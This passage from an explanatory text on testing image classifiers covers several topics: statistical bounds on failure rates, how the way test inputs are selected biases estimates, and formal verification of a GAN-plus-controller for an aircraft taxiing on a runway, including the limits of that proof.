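- The test inputs must come from the distribution that the classifier will meet in use. Images from one hospital give no bound for another.
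- The tests must be independent. Three thousand consecutive frames from one drive show much the same road, and may be worth little more than one test.
- The oracle must recognise failures. If it misses half of them, the tester needs 5,990 tests without a detected failure to make the same claim.

The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across all cases. For a group that makes up 1 percent of cases, 3,000 tests include only about 30 of its members, and 30 passes show only that the group's failure rate is below about 9.5 percent.

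A tester can easily draw 3,000 independent codes from a VAE, but the resulting bound applies only to images the VAE generates. A failure rate of 0.1 percent can also be too high for a system that makes many decisions. At that rate, a camera system that classifies 20 images per second would make a mistake every 50 seconds on average, although the mistakes would probably come in clusters.

### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

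A single confirmed failure proves that a fault exists, however the tester found it. But to estimate how often the classifier fails, the tester has to know how the inputs were chosen. Byun and colleagues selected test digits from the same pool in two ways and ran them on the same network. The network failed on 11 percent of the digits when they picked at random, and on 41 percent when they started with the digits on which it was least certain. Only the 11 percent figure estimates the failure rate on the whole pool.

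Choosing uncertain images first is still a good way to find failures, especially when people have to label each image. Byun (2022), in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, reports that the 20 percent of images ranked most uncertain contained 80 percent of the failures, so their failure rate was four times the overall rate.

A tester can correct for the selection if its effect is known. The table uses the CIT4DNN results for digits, which come from testing three separate regions of the latent space.

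| Share of all codes | Images tested | Disagreements | Rate in the region | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14,658 | 768 | 5.2% | 5.19% |
| 0.99% | 15,825 | 1,792 | 11.3% | 0.11% |
| 0.0099% | 16,073 | 3,145 | 19.6% | 0.002% |

Pooling all the tests gives a disagreement rate of 12.3 percent. Weighting each region by its share of the codes gives 5.3 percent. The weighted rate is still approximate, because CIT4DNN selects images to cover combinations rather than sampling at random within each region. It also applies to random codes from the VAE, and the rate on real handwriting may differ.

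Failures found by a gradient-based or genetic search can't be converted into a failure rate for ordinary use, because nobody knows how much more likely the search is than ordinary use to reach a given image. A thousand such failures could all come from a situation that almost never occurs. A search that finds no failures doesn't put a bound on the failure rate either, since it may have missed the images that cause them.

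### Proving a property for every code in a region

A verifier is a program that can prove a statement about every input to a network within a region, even though there are far too many to test one by one. It calculates with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a neuron computes $2z_1 - z_2 + 1$ and replaces negative results with zero, and both inputs lie between −0.8 and 0.8. The sum must lie between −1.4 and 3.4, so the output lies between 0 and 3.4. The verifier passes this range to the next layer and continues to the end of the network.

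The ranges can become too wide to prove anything, because they are calculated as if all the neurons could reach their extremes at once, and neurons that depend on the same inputs can't. The verifier then divides the region into smaller ones and checks each separately.

Running a verifier on all possible pixel values would be of little use, because most of those images are static. Randomised smoothing, described earlier, gives guarantees for small pixel changes around one image. To cover larger, visible changes, a tester can join a generator $G$ to the classifier and verify the combined network. For a region $Z$ of codes that should all show class $y$, the property to prove is

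$$\min_{z \in Z}\left[u_y(G(z)) - \max_{k \neq y} u_k(G(z))\right] > 0,$$

where $u_k$ is the logit of class $k$. If this holds, the classifier gives the label $y$ to every image that the generator can produce from the region. Someone still has to make sure that $y$ is the correct label throughout, or the proof will guarantee a mistake.

### An aircraft on a runway

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used this approach for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, $p$, and its heading error, $\theta$, from a wing camera's image. A rule then sets the steering angle to $-0.74p - 0.44\theta$.

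The researchers trained a conditional GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its inputs are $p$, $\theta$ and two latent numbers, which represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. After they joined the GAN to the steering network, the verifier had to deal with four inputs instead of 128 pixel values. The proof had three steps:

1. Divide the possible combinations of $p$ and $\theta$ into a grid of 128 by 128, or 16,384 cells.
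2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angle over every position and heading in the cell and every allowed latent code.
3. Use the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

A cell is safe if no possible path from it leads off the runway. Because the calculation includes some movements that can't happen, a cell that fails this check may still be safe. The proof showed that the aircraft would stay on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error was reasonably small. If that error was below 10 degrees, the aircraft would be near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there. Simulations had suggested the same, but they covered only a few starting positions.

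### What the proof leaves out

The guarantee applies only to images the GAN can produce. The training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. They also excluded the outer part of the latent space, where the GAN often produced images with artefacts.

A poor generator can make a proof easier. One of the GANs that Katz and colleagues tried produced only images from between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on it would not have covered any view that includes a dash, and the verifier would have given no warning.

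Katz and colleagues looked for such gaps by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. The generator they chose came much closer than the one that missed the dashes. But it rarely matched an image exactly, so strictly speaking, the proof doesn't cover even the training images.

The images also had to be very simple. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes how Katz and colleagues reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grayscale images of 8 by 16, and replaced the original GAN with a smaller network that imitated it. The proof therefore applies to a steering network that takes 128 numbers as input, instead of the 216,000 in the original camera image.

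Verification has since moved to other tasks, but slowly. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still uses the taxiing problem as one of its two benchmarks. The other is emergency braking, in which a network estimates distance from a car's camera images. A method from 2025 replaced that camera with a GAN and checked every image the GAN could produce for each cell of a 100-by-100 grid, yet the 2026 paper describes this benchmark as open. It reports its computing time in hours on an NVIDIA H100, a powerful data-centre chip.

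Random sampling can help measure how far real images lie from those the generator can produce. If 2,995 independent images from actual use all lie within a certain distance of the generator's images, a tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.1 percent of future images will lie further away. A proof would then have to cover every image within that distance, not only those the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues proposed a step in this direction, combining the generator's variation with small changes to pixel values, but left it to future work.
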